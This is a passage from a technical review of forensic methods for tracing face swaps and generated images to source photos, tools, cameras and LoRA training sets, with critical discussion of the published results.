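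Several generators also accept more than one photo, which multiplies the combinations to test. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation through Identity Memory* (2026) explains that PhotoMaker combines the photos into a single representation of the person, which makes the result less sensitive to any one of them. This helps the user but makes the individual photos harder to identify. *TRACE-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that take several reference images, lists OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana series among the capable ones. The seed search doesn't work on these two because it needs the model's own image encoder, which neither company has released.

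When the seed can't be found, the investigator is left with running each candidate photo on many different seeds. Suppose some measurement of the face averages 0 with photo A and Δ with photo B, and that it varies from seed to seed in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the two photos are equally likely, the best guess is whichever average is nearer to the questioned picture, and the chance of being right is

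Φ(Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If Δ equals σ, the chance is 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Further runs don't improve that figure, but more questioned pictures from the same photo do. If somebody posted nine, all made from one photo with the same settings but different seeds, the investigator could average the measurement over them. The spread would shrink to a third, and the chance of choosing correctly would rise to 93 percent.

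## Traces of people, tools and cameras in the finished picture

Re-creating a picture requires candidate photos and a good idea of which program made it. An investigator who has neither can still examine the picture itself. It may contain features left over from the face that a swap replaced, patterns left by the software, and noise from a camera's sensor. These traces arise by accident, so nobody needs to have embedded a mark in a photo beforehand.

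Most traces in the finished picture lead back to the base photo or the program. The identity photo leaves much less behind, because a tool like InSwapper uses it only as a list of 512 numbers.

### The person whose face the swap replaced

When a face swap works well, ordinary face recognition will identify the person whose face the tool inserted, which is a person-level result. The swap also keeps some of the identity of the person in the base photo. Cheng and colleagues tested this on swaps from four methods, using an ArcFace network to find the closest match for each swap among 1,000 people whose faces the tools had replaced. The closest match was the right person 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

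Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this residue. First, swappers are meant to take a person's identity from one photo and attributes such as expression and pose from the other, but they can't separate the two cleanly, so some identity from the base photo carries over with its attributes. Second, the embedding of the identity photo shifts with pose and expression, so it doesn't fully determine the new face.

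To check whether attributes such as expression reveal identity, researchers used StyleGAN, a face generator whose 18 layers control features from coarse to fine. They kept the settings of the first 12 layers fixed, which produced different people with nearly the same expression. They then measured the expressions with the EMOCA network. Measurements for different people had a cosine similarity above 0.9, yet a simple classifier could use them to tell six people apart with over 99 percent accuracy. This was an easy test because the 50 pictures of each person differed only in random noise. The result shows that expression data can reveal whose face it is, but the test did not measure how much of that information gets through a face swapper.

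Their system, FaceTracer, tries to extract the residue in three steps:

1. It crops and aligns the face to 112 × 112 pixels. A vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another, then computes a description that mixes both people.
2. A disentangling module takes this description and, if possible, a description of a reference photo of the person being impersonated. It tries to remove whatever belongs to that person and outputs 512 numbers for the replaced face. Without a reference photo, the system uses a blank image.
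3. The program compares the output with an identity pool, a collection of stored embeddings such as a police force might hold, and picks the entry with the highest cosine similarity.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network much as researchers train ArcFace, except that the correct answer for each swap is the replaced person. During training, the program computes the correct answer's score from cos(φ + 0.5) instead of cos φ, where φ is the angle in radians between the network's output and the vector that represents this person. This lowers the score, so the network has to bring its output much closer to that vector.

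They describe their face-swapping dataset as having more than a million images of 30,000 identities. In the main experiments, however, they trained a separate model for each swapping method, using 113,284 to 273,875 swaps plus 27,816 unswapped photos. They tested each model on identities that were not in its training data. The table shows how often, in percent, the right entry ranked first.

| Swapping method | Reference photos in training and testing | Reference photos in training only | No reference photos |
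|---|---|---|---|
| HiRes | 98.8 | 99.3 | 93.3 |
| FaceShifter | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| SimSwap | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| InfoSwap | 98.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |

Once trained, the network did just as well without a reference photo. It seems to detect the residue directly, without subtracting the impersonated person. Maps of the areas that most affected its output highlighted the hair, face shape, cheeks, forehead and bridge of the nose, which face-swapping tools change relatively little.

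FaceTracer also worked on unfamiliar tools. A model trained only on HiRes swaps got 92.8 percent right on 1,000 images from six methods. Accuracy was lower for two of the six, MegaFS and DiffSwap, which don't explicitly separate identity from attributes. On 50 swaps made with the commercial apps Faceover and DeepFaker, accuracy was 100 and 96 percent, respectively. Blurring and JPEG compression reduced accuracy only slightly, while added noise and colour changes reduced it more. When a second person's face was put over the first swap, the system still found the original person in 96 to 100 percent of cases if it had reference photos. Low-resolution video was harder, and the system often needed several frames.

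These figures may overstate how well FaceTracer recognises a person, as opposed to finding the photo used as the base of a swap. The photos came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photos, and the training set had 28,000 "identities" but only 27,816 unswapped images. Zhang and colleagues write that the number of images per identity varies, but many identities may consist of a single photo. If so, the pool's entry for a person would come from the same photo used as the base of the swap, and the matching hair, pose and lighting would make the task easier. A police database would hold a different photo, perhaps taken years earlier.

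The comparison with ordinary face recognition is also odd. Zhang and colleagues report that ArcFace ranked the right entry first in less than 0.1 percent of cases, about what guessing would achieve with 2,000 entries. Cheng and colleagues got 5.5 percent with 1,000. The lower figure may be because the pool held embeddings made by FaceTracer, since embeddings from different networks can't be compared.

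Accuracy stayed steady as the pool grew from 500 to 2,000 entries, but a national database could have millions. Even with a threshold that only one stranger in 100,000 would pass, a search of 10 million people would produce about 100 false matches. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that the right person is in the pool, though they also tested a threshold for rejecting pictures of people who aren't.

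The usefulness of a correct match depends on the case. In video-call fraud, the replaced face is the fraudster's own, so a match identifies the offender. If someone puts a colleague's face on a nude photo from the internet, a match identifies the model in that photo, who may be a second victim. The person who made the picture may not appear in either photo. Knowing the model's identity could still help an investigator find the base photo, which would make re-creation much easier. The residue contains no information about which photo of the colleague the tool used.

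### Redrawing the replaced face

Some systems try to draw the replaced face instead of matching it to a database. *Deepfake Face Traceability with Disentangling Reversing Network* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt. Its redrawn faces had an average similarity to the originals of 0.81 on one video collection and 0.71 on another. The researchers took one frame per second from the videos and divided the frames at random, so the network could be tested on people who also appeared in its training data. It did badly when the two people in a swap differed in gender or skin colour, or when the swap was poor.

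Cheng and colleagues designed IDRetracor to work on people it hasn't seen. It estimates which swapping method produced the picture and adjusts itself accordingly. A classifier gives a weight ω to each of four sets of image filters δ, and the program combines them:

δ_final = ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ + ω₄δ₄

A second network uses the combined filters to redraw the face. Training penalises differences between the redrawn face and the real base face, both in their pixels and in their ArcFace embeddings.

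Each IDRetracor model works for only one swapped-in face. For the actress Fan Bingbing, Cheng and colleagues made 150,000 training swaps with each of four methods, putting her face on photos of 4,636 people. They tested the model on swaps involving 1,301 other people and photos of Fan that it had not seen. The average similarity to the replaced face rose from 0.11 in the swap to 0.65 in the redrawn version. In searches among 1,000 people, the right person ranked first in 85.7 percent of cases and in the top five in 96.0 percent. Models for the actress Ariel Lin and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo did about as well.

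Needing a separate model is a serious limitation. A company might train one for an executive whom fraudsters often impersonate, but most victims of face swaps will not have one ready. The system also had more trouble with E4S, the method that transfers texture region by region, because E4S removes more of the base person's skin colour and expression.

In *DFREC*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) try to recover both the inserted face and the one it replaced from a single picture, without a separate model for each person. One network estimates how much of each pixel comes from the inserted face. A second uses the parts from that face to redraw it, and also picks out any remaining features of the replaced face. A third covers half of the picture's patches, mainly in the swapped area, and fills them in using the rest of the picture and those remaining features.

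On three sets of swaps made from celebrity photos, the average similarity to the replaced face rose from 0.23–0.32 before recovery to 0.70–0.76 after it. On three sets made from news videos, it rose from 0.35–0.43 to 0.50–0.54. These scores come from FaceNet, another face-recognition network, so they aren't directly comparable with IDRetracor's. Blurring, noise and moderate JPEG compression lowered them only slightly. When Yu and colleagues trained the system on one swapping method and tested it on another, the scores were often lower, in one case 0.45.

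Yu and colleagues also report a "recovery accuracy" of 98 to 100 percent, but this measures how well the system distinguishes swaps from real photos, not how accurately it redraws the original face. The program labels a picture as fake if the redrawn face has a similarity of less than 0.9 to the face in the picture. A badly redrawn face would pass this test as easily as a good one, since it would also differ from the swap.

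Cheng and colleagues call the recovered faces "non-repudiable intrinsic evidence", which goes much too far. A redrawn face is an estimate, and many of its details come from what the network learned about other faces. They found that without the penalty on the embedding, IDRetracor's faces were too smooth and sometimes had errors around the eyes. With the penalty, it added details that made the face more similar to the right person, but such details can look convincing even if they couldn't have been recovered from the swap. They also swapped the redrawn faces again and got results much like the original swaps. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a redrawn face is correct, because somewhat different base faces can produce nearly the same swap.

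A redrawn face is most useful as a lead. If a search with it turns up a possible base photo, the investigator can compare the background, clothing and hair with those in the swap. A close match in these details is much stronger evidence than the redrawn face, even if the network got parts of the face wrong.

DFREC's attempt to redraw the inserted face is more relevant to finding the identity photo, but Yu and colleagues report similarity scores only for the replaced face. Even a high score for the inserted face would support only a person-level claim. To test photo-level tracing, they would have to check whether the redrawn face is closer to the identity photo than to other photos of the same person, for example in expression or head angle. Such a test could be worth running because embeddings retain some of this information.

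### Fingerprints of the software

Many image generators start with a small grid of values and enlarge it several times to make a picture. Each enlargement computes new values from neighbouring ones by a fixed rule, which can leave a faint, regular pattern, called a fingerprint or signature, across the whole picture. Colbois (2025) reports in *Face morphing attacks in the era of deepfakes* that most researchers think these enlargement steps are the main cause of the patterns, although they don't fully understand them.

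To learn a generator's fingerprint, a program can take n pictures from it, smooth each one to remove noise, and subtract the smoothed version from the original. It then averages what is left:

F = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − d(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a picture and d(xᵢ) is its smoothed version. Details that vary from picture to picture mostly cancel out, leaving the shared pattern. To attribute a new picture, the program calculates the same difference for it, correlates the result with each known fingerprint, and chooses the strongest match.

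The pattern is much easier to see in an average of many pictures than in a single one. Averaging 1,000 pictures reduces unrelated detail by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), but an investigator may have only one picture. Ordinary photos can also contain regular patterns, such as those from JPEG compression.

More recent systems usually train a neural network on labelled pictures from each generator, and the network learns the differences between them. Another option is to train a small classifier on the output of a general vision network that was trained only on real photos. Colbois compared these approaches on face morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Of the six algorithms used to make the morphs, two warp and blend the original photos, three use the StyleGAN2 generator, and one uses a diffusion model.

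When the training and test morphs came from the same photo collection, all 15 systems named the right algorithm in at least 96.5 percent of cases. When the test morphs came from a different collection, accuracy fell to between 24 and 78 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Printing and scanning the morphs reduced accuracy even more. Most systems trained only on digital morphs did no better on scanned ones than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the best reached 48 percent. Adding scanned morphs to the training data brought accuracy back to about 95 percent or more, so the traces had survived printing and scanning in some form.

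Colbois also made the task easier by using only morphs from known algorithms. In practice, a picture may come from a program outside the known set. For generators of synthetic faces, *Face-trace* (2026) aims to discover new generators as well as recognise known ones.

In *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025) found a similar weakness in systems that identify which method was used to make a face swap or other manipulated video. They trained five networks to do this and tested them on the same methods in other datasets. Average accuracy was about 98 percent within a dataset but 21 to 24 percent across datasets. For a method labelled FaceSwap, accuracy across datasets was almost zero.

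Several things could explain the drop. The videos differ in their cameras, resolution, lighting and compression, and a network may learn these differences along with the traces of the software. The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. For example, one dataset's "DeepFakes" videos come from an improved version of the program used in another. Better training data helped in some cases. Networks trained on the recent DFPlatter dataset recognised the FSGAN method with at least 98 percent accuracy in a second dataset, but only 63 to 69 percent in a third.

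A system that reports "InSwapper, 98 percent" may therefore be right much less than 98 percent of the time. An investigator would need to test it on face swaps that resemble the questioned picture, including any resizing and compression by a messaging app. If the picture has been printed, the test swaps should be printed too.

Repeated editing can also mislead detectors, which are programs that label a picture as real or fake. In *FakeChain*, Heo and Woo (2025) tested detectors on pictures made in up to three steps with the face swapper FaceFusion, two StyleGAN-type generators and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Performance depended heavily on the last step. When the last tool differed from the kind in the training data, the F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms into one number, fell by as much as 58.83 percent.

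Heo and Woo tested detection, so their result doesn't directly show how often a system would name the wrong tool. But if detectors rely mostly on traces of the last step, systems that name tools may do the same. If someone swaps a face with InSwapper and then runs the whole picture through a diffusion model to improve the skin, the result may carry mainly the diffusion model's traces. An investigator could then correctly identify the diffusion model but miss InSwapper, which read the identity photo. FaceTracer's good results on double swaps suggest that features of the base person can survive steps that erase the software's traces, but this may not hold for a diffusion model that redraws the whole picture.

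A reliable fingerprint supports only a claim about the tool, because everyone who uses the same program leaves much the same fingerprint.

Fine-tuned models could be an exception. Colbois notes that training a generator further can change the traces these systems rely on. One of the StyleGAN2 morphing algorithms used a fine-tuned version of the generator, and several of the networks distinguished its morphs from those made with the unmodified generator. If a LoRA also changed the fingerprint in a recognisable way, an investigator could compare the questioned picture with new ones made with a LoRA found on a suspect's computer. A match would help show that this LoRA was used to make the picture, though a set-level claim would also need evidence of which photos the LoRA was trained on. The StyleGAN2 results only weakly support this idea, since a LoRA may change the model much less and users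 can combine several LoRAs in one picture.

### Sensor noise

A camera can also leave a trace. The pixels on its sensor respond to light slightly differently. One may read half a percent too bright and its neighbour slightly too dark, and these differences stay much the same from photo to photo. This pattern is called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). Colbois explains that it can be characteristic of an individual camera, and that a fully generated picture isn't expected to have it.

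A simple model of a photo is

y = (1 + K) ⊗ y₀ + ε

where y₀ is the picture that a perfect sensor would record, K is the sensor's pattern and ε is other noise. To estimate K, an investigator takes a number of photos with the camera, smooths each one, and averages the differences between the originals and the smoothed versions, giving more weight to brighter areas. The investigator then checks whether the same pattern appears in the questioned picture. The method is much like the one for a generator's fingerprint, but here the pattern belongs to a physical device.

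A typical face-swapping tool changes only the face, so the background, clothes and much of the hair should keep the sensor noise pattern of the camera that took the base photo. That pattern should be weak or missing where the tool drew the new face, which may also help show that someone replaced the face.

The noise pattern from the identity photo's camera is very unlikely to survive in the finished picture. If the face in that photo is 1,120 pixels wide, shrinking it to 112 pixels averages about 100 sensor pixels into each new one, which reduces the pattern to roughly a tenth of its strength. After that, only the embedding reaches the part of the swapper that draws the new face. Even if the embedding kept a faint trace of the noise, the new face's pixels would no longer line up with those on the original sensor.

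The number of usable pixels also matters. If two patterns are unrelated and their pixels are independent, their correlation typically varies around zero by about 1/√N, where N is the number of pixels. With a million background pixels, that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would stand out clearly. In a face crop of 112 × 112 pixels, the typical variation is 1/112, or about 0.009, so a correlation of 0.01 could easily be chance.

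AnyPhoto and similar generators take in more detail from a reference photo than InSwapper does, but they still compress the face and redraw it, so there is little reason to expect sensor noise to get through. The same is true of a LoRA, because the photos affect the picture only through the model's weights. With these tools, the absence of a camera's pattern does not indicate whether someone used photos from that camera.

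All of this follows from how the tools process photos, and an experiment could check it fairly easily. Researchers could make swaps using identity photos from one known camera and base photos from another, then test the face and the background separately for each camera's pattern, before and after compression. Repeating the test on several swappers would show which ones leave the background intact. Some diffusion tools may not, because they encode and decode the whole picture even when they change only the face.

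Later editing can also hide the pattern. Cropping and resizing move the pixels out of line with the sensor, so the investigator has to work out the original size and position. Strong compression removes fine noise. Many phones also combine several exposures into one photo, which can make the pattern harder to measure.

If the pattern survives, it supports a claim about the camera that took the base photo, which is separate from the four claims about people, photos, sets and tools. In video-call fraud, the base images come from the fraudster's own camera, so a match with a webcam found in a suspect's home could be valuable. If someone copied the base photo from a website, the match leads to the photographer, who may know nothing about the swap. If someone photographs the finished picture on a screen, the new photo will have the second camera's sensor noise across the whole image, including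 the swapped face.

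## Testing whether photos were in a fine-tuning set

An investigator can learn almost nothing about the photos used to train a LoRA from traces in a finished picture. But an investigator who has the LoRA file, or can at least make new pictures with it, can test the model itself. Researchers use the term membership inference for judging from a model's behaviour whether particular data was in its training set. The method relies on overfitting. A model trained repeatedly on the same few photos fits them more closely than other photos of the same kind, and a test can measure the difference.

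A positive result supports only the first half of a set-level claim, that someone trained the model on these photos. It does not show whether the model made the questioned picture or how much each photo influenced that picture.

### One photo, a set or a person

A test for one photo is meant to show whether that photo was in the fine-tuning set. A test for a group of photos is meant to show whether all or much of the group was. A test for a person is meant to show whether the fine-tuning set contained any photo of that person, including photos the investigator has never seen. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, call this last kind of test "identity inference".

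To check a test for whether a person is in the fine-tuning set, researchers should compare people in the set with people who aren't. To check a test for a single photo, they should compare photos in the set with unused photos of the same people, ideally from the same occasions. A test might identify perfectly which people are in the set and still do no better than guessing which photos of one person were used. Pictures from a LoRA of one person usually make it obvious who that person is, so the dispute will mostly be about which photos it was trained on.

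### Measuring the model's error

The most direct test repeats a single step of training. The investigator adds a known amount of random noise to the photo:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the photo, in the compressed form that the model works with, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photo remains at noise level t. The model then predicts the noise from the noisy photo and a caption c, and the investigator measures the error:

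L(x₀) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

A single measurement of the error depends heavily on the noise drawn, so the investigator averages over many draws and several noise levels. Training reduces this error for the photos in the fine-tuning set D, so a low average suggests that the photo was among them.

Some photos are simply easier than others, though. A portrait against a white wall may have a low error in any model. With a LoRA, the investigator can correct for this by running the same base model without it:

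score = L_base(x₀) − L_LoRA(x₀)

In an invented example, adding the LoRA lowers the error on the white-wall portrait from 0.05 to 0.04 and the error on a street photo from 0.14 to 0.09. The street photo's error is higher both with and without the LoRA, but it falls five times as much, so the street photo is the better candidate for having been in the fine-tuning set.

Even this correction is incomplete. A LoRA of a person has learned the face, so it probably reduces the error on unused photos of that person too. The investigator needs to know how much improvement to expect for a photo of this person that wasn't in the set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a test that deals with this problem, the Likelihood Ratio Attack. In outline, the investigator trains some comparison models with the photo and others without it, records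 the score s that each gives, and calculates

Λ = p(s | photo in the set) / p(s | photo not in the set)

where s is now the score from the suspected model. A value of 20 means that the score is 20 times more probable if the photo was in the set. Researchers have since adapted the method to diffusion models. It is expensive for a large model, but a LoRA takes only tens of minutes to train, so an investigator could make a few dozen for comparison.

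Carlini and colleagues also objected to reporting average accuracy, which can look good even when a test can't confidently identify a single training example. They recommended reporting how many training examples a test identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or less, and found that most earlier tests did badly by this measure. Their own test was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates.

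A more recent method, LoFIT, uses captions. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) reports that a model fits a training photo closely to its own caption, so shifting the model's prediction towards the one for a different caption reduces the error only slightly. The same shift reduces the error more for an unused photo. LoFIT detected membership earlier in fine-tuning than the tests it was compared with. It works best with the original training captions, which an investigator may not have, and is less effective with captions written by software. It also needs the model's noise predictions, so it can't test a service that returns only finished pictures.

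The starting noise may provide another signal. In the usual set-up, ᾱ_t never quite reaches zero, so even the noisiest version of a training photo keeps a faint trace of the original. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) reports that models learn to associate these traces with the training images, and that this poses a significant privacy risk in fine-tuned models.

### Using only the finished pictures

If a service hides everything except its pictures, the investigator can prompt the model with a photo's caption and see how closely the results resemble the photo. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, generate m pictures from the caption and calculate

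s = f(S(I, G₁), …, S(I, G_m))

where I is the candidate photo, G₁ to G_m are the generated pictures, S is a similarity score computed from image features, and f combines the m scores. To learn which values of s indicate membership, they train "shadow" models that imitate the suspected one, using photos whose membership they know. A small classifier then learns from those examples.

Pang and Wang fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three collections of captioned images: CelebA-Dialog (celebrity faces), WIT and MS COCO. They report AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93, respectively. They considered investigators with different amounts of knowledge, including some who didn't have the photo's caption. In some scenarios, half of the investigator's own images came from the real fine-tuning set, which is a generous assumption since the investigator is trying to find out what that set contained.

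The caption may account for much of this success. In a varied collection, "a smiling woman with blond hair and a fringe" applies to few photos, and an overfitted model may generate something close to one of them when given that caption. In a typical LoRA of one person, every caption contains the same trigger word and the rest may be brief, so a single prompt could bring out features of any photo in the set.

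Pang and Wang also tried the method on seven models from CivitAI that imitate art styles. For the Van Gogh model, "member" pictures had an average similarity of 0.92 and "non-members" 0.44, with an AUC of 0.91. But they counted pictures in the same style as members, and pictures unrelated to the fine-tuning set as non-members. A model trained on half of Van Gogh's paintings could pass this test even if the "members" all came from the other half. The AUCs for the seven models, from 0.86 to 0.91, show that the method recognises a style, but not whether it can tell which paintings a model was trained on.

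People who expect such tests can also weaken them by changing how they train the model. Pang and Wang found that one way to do this is DP-SGD, a training method that limits each image's effect on the weights and adds noise.

### Portraits from two Danish universities

In *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) measured how much the choice of comparison photos matters. They collected staff portraits from the websites of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and Aalborg University (AAU). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,120 of the DTU portraits and set aside another 1,103. Software wrote the captions, which all began "a dtu headshot of a".

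The test itself had three steps:

1. They generated 2,500 pictures from the fine-tuned model with the prompt "a dtu headshot".
2. They fine-tuned a second copy of Stable Diffusion on 1,120 AAU portraits and generated 2,500 pictures from that.
3. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell the two groups of generated pictures apart, then applied it to real photos. A photo that looked more like the DTU group counted as a likely member.

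Generating the AAU pictures took extra work, but if only the other group had been generated, the classifier could have learned to spot generated pictures, which would be useless for sorting real photos. When Holme and colleagues tested the classifier against an outside collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the AUC was 0.71 after training with real AAU portraits and 0.89 after training with generated ones.

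The table shows the main results. In each row, the classifier had to separate the DTU portraits used for fine-tuning from the photos named in the second column.

| Version of the test | Comparison photos | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unused AAU portraits | 0.86 |
| Standard | Unused DTU portraits | 0.53 |
| Half the fine-tuning photos from LFW | Unused AAU portraits | 0.83 |
| "DTU" pictures from a model without fine-tuning | Unused AAU portraits | 0.66 |
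| Both groups from a model without fine-tuning | Unused AAU portraits | 0.54 |
| Visible logo on the fine-tuning photos | Unused AAU portraits | 1.00 |
| Hidden logo on the fine-tuning photos | Unused AAU portraits | 0.83 |

The first two rows use the same kind of model and classifier, so the large drop comes from the comparison photos. The classifier had learned to tell DTU-style pictures from AAU-style ones. Holme and colleagues don't know exactly which differences it used, but suggest that photos taken at the same organisation share some features. Lighting, backdrop and cropping are plausible examples. Unused DTU portraits have the same look as used ones, so the classifier scored them about as high. If DTU had accused someone of using a particular professor's portrait, a high score on this test would have been very little evidence that the accusation was true.

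Holme and colleagues conclude that the method works for a dataset as a whole but not for single photos. Even the conclusion about datasets needs some care, because a model fine-tuned on the 1,103 portraits they set aside would presumably have produced the same DTU look, and the classifier would then have flagged the 1,120 unused portraits. The result supports the claim that someone trained the model on portraits like DTU's, which may be enough for a university that owns every portrait in this style. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know which of two albums was used to train a LoRA.

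In a sound test, a weak signal from each photo can still add up across a set. If scores for used and unused photos follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a standardized difference, d, of about 0.11. With n used and n unused photos and independent scores, the expected difference between the two averages is d√(n/2) standard errors. For 1,100 photos in each group, that is about 2.5, which might be a real trace of membership if Holme and colleagues divided the portraits at random. For a LoRA trained on 15 photos, it is 0.3, which an investigator couldn't distinguish from chance. To reach three standard errors with 15 photos in each group, a test would need an AUC of about 0.78 on single photos.

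The controls without fine-tuning also show that a model can produce an AUC well above 0.5 without having been trained on the photos in question. When both groups of generated pictures came from the ordinary Stable Diffusion model, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. But when only the "DTU" pictures came from the ordinary model, and the AAU pictures still came from the fine-tuned one, the AUC was 0.66. As far as the researchers knew, the ordinary model had not been trained on DTU's portraits. The classifier could still recognise AAU portraits, and it treated everything else as more likely to be a member. Holme and colleagues accept that this inflated their main results. It also makes 0.5 the wrong baseline for an investigator.

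The length of fine-tuning had little effect on the test's performance. The AUC was 0.86 after 50 passes through the photos, 0.82 after 100 and 0.86 after 400. Changing the prompt to "a profile picture" gave an AUC of 0.82, which was not significantly different.

The guidance scale had more effect. This setting, s, controls how strongly the prompt steers each step:

ε_t = ε_uncond + s · (ε_prompt − ε_uncond)

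Here ε_uncond is the model's noise prediction without the prompt, and ε_prompt is its prediction with the prompt. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, yet the model still produced headshots after 400 passes, and the AUC was 0.70. The AUC rose to 0.87 at s = 4 and 0.89 at s = 8, then fell to 0.85 at s = 12 and 0.58 at s = 16, where the faces were visibly distorted. The test did better when the generated pictures were statistically closer to the real DTU portraits. An investigator who can choose s should therefore try several values, preferably on models whose training photos are known.

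The visible mark was a DTU logo in the top right corner. The fine-tuned model reproduced the logo and the classifier learned to detect it, raising the AUC to 1.00, but the comparison photos had no logo. Unused DTU portraits with the same logo would almost certainly have scored just as high, so this test also identifies a collection rather than the individual photos used. The hidden mark, a nearly invisible DTU logo laid over the photo, gave no better results than unmarked photos. Either the model didn't learn it or the classifier couldn't detect it. Researchers have designed other hidden marks to survive training.

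The Danish results fit an older, more general finding. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag unused examples that closely resemble a training example. They imagine a court case in which an auditor presents a positive result and the defendant responds by showing how often the same test flags similar data that wasn't used in training. They conclude that tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of them were in the training set. All photos of one person are similar in this sense, especially frames from one burst.

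### Testing for a person

Vora and colleagues developed separate tests for a photo and for a person. Both need full access to the model. The photo test covers parts of the face, such as the eyes or the mouth, adds noise, and has the model restore the picture. For each covered version i, it records how the restoration error changes from step to step and combines three measures of unsteadiness:

C = 1 / (1 + average of (CVᵢ + |Sᵢ| + ΔEᵢ))

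CV is the standard deviation of the error divided by its mean, S measures how lopsided the errors are, and ΔE is the average change from one step to the next. Steadier errors bring C closer to 1. Vora and colleagues treat a C of 0.6 or more as a sign of membership.

The person test takes several photos of one person and calculates the average restoration error, μ, and its average variation over the steps, σ:

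S_person = exp(−(σ + μ))

A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match, so σ + μ must be no more than about 0.69. The test does not correct for easy photos, so a person who always posts sharp, plain studio portraits might score higher than someone who posts cluttered holiday snaps, even if neither person's photos were in the training set.

Vora and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on two face collections, LFW and CelebA. The photo test had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91 on LFW and 0.70 to 0.72 on CelebA. With eight photos per person, the person test did best on a latent diffusion model, the same type as Stable Diffusion, with AUCs of 0.90 on LFW and 0.74 on CelebA. LFW has about 13,000 photos and CelebA more than 200,000, so the models may have memorised more of each LFW photo. Photos used to train a LoRA on a set of 15 might be even easier to detect, but they didn't test any fine-tuned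 models.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes two incompatible ways of splitting the data. One is a random split of photos, which could put the same person in both the training set and the comparison set. The other is a split by person, with no overlap. If the split was by person, the photo test never had to separate used from unused photos of the same face. In the person test, every photo of a person in the training group would have been a training photo, so a high score wouldn't show that the test works with other photos of that person, which is the main thing a victim would need it to do.

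Man, Wei and Chen (2025) use a different approach, called D-Plus-Minus, in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one item of data will hardly change a result. They look for signs of the opposite, namely that a model's output depends heavily on a particular person, building or painting style.

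Given three to six photos of a person, they make two altered copies of the suspected model. One gets further training on the photos. The other gets training in the reverse direction, which increases its error on them and makes it "unlearn" the person. They then generate pictures from the original and both copies, convert them to CLIP embeddings, and calculate

Δ = cos(original, further trained) − cos(original, unlearned)

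A model already trained on photos of the person should change little with further training and a lot with unlearning, which gives a high Δ. Man and colleagues convert Δ to a final score by rescaling it with the lowest and highest values among all the faces tested. An investigator checking only one person would therefore need a reference group first.

The face test set has 191 people, 91 of them in known training data and 100 outside it. The AUC was 0.90 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.81 for SANA, 0.75 for FLUX.1 and 0.70 for SDXL. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, heavy JPEG compression lowered the AUC by less than 0.02.

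The two groups of people probably differ in more than whether they appear in the training data. People in the first group, such as David Beckham, come from widely used datasets, and Man and colleagues gathered more pictures of them from the internet. The photos of the second group are recent social media uploads. Fame, the age of the photos and picture style could all affect how a model responds. The method also targets the huge training sets of base models, where whether a person was included is a more interesting question than it is for a LoRA named after someone. It uses several pictures of a person, which needn't be the training photos, so a high score is weak evidence that any particular photo was used.

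None of these face studies compared the training photos with other photos of the same person, which is the comparison that matters most for a LoRA of one person. Researchers could easily do this by taking 30 photos of each of 100 volunteers, training a LoRA for each person on 15 photos chosen at random, and testing all 30. Random selection would spread clothes, lighting and age evenly between the two groups. They could then repeat the test with photos from a single afternoon, and report how many training photos the test catches at a very low false positive rate. Holme, Vora, Man and their colleagues rely mainly on AUC, which doesn't show how many it would catch at that rate.

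### What the weights reveal

A LoRA file contains some information that an investigator can read without any candidate photos. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, found that it can reveal roughly how many images were in the fine-tuning set. With a fixed number of training steps, a smaller set means more repetitions of each image, so the model overfits faster and the weights tend to move further from zero. A simple measure of this for one layer is the sum of its squared changes:

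s = Σ (ΔWᵢⱼ)², where ΔW = BA

Their more detailed method, DSiRe, calculates the singular values of each LoRA matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. For every layer, it finds the most similar layer among reference LoRAs with known set sizes. It then predicts the set size that appears most often among these matches.

For sets of one to six images, DSiRe predicted the exact number 69 percent of the time and was off by 0.36 images on average. In a test with sets of 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images, it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. That test contained no sets of 15 or 25, so it doesn't show how precisely the method can count images in larger sets.

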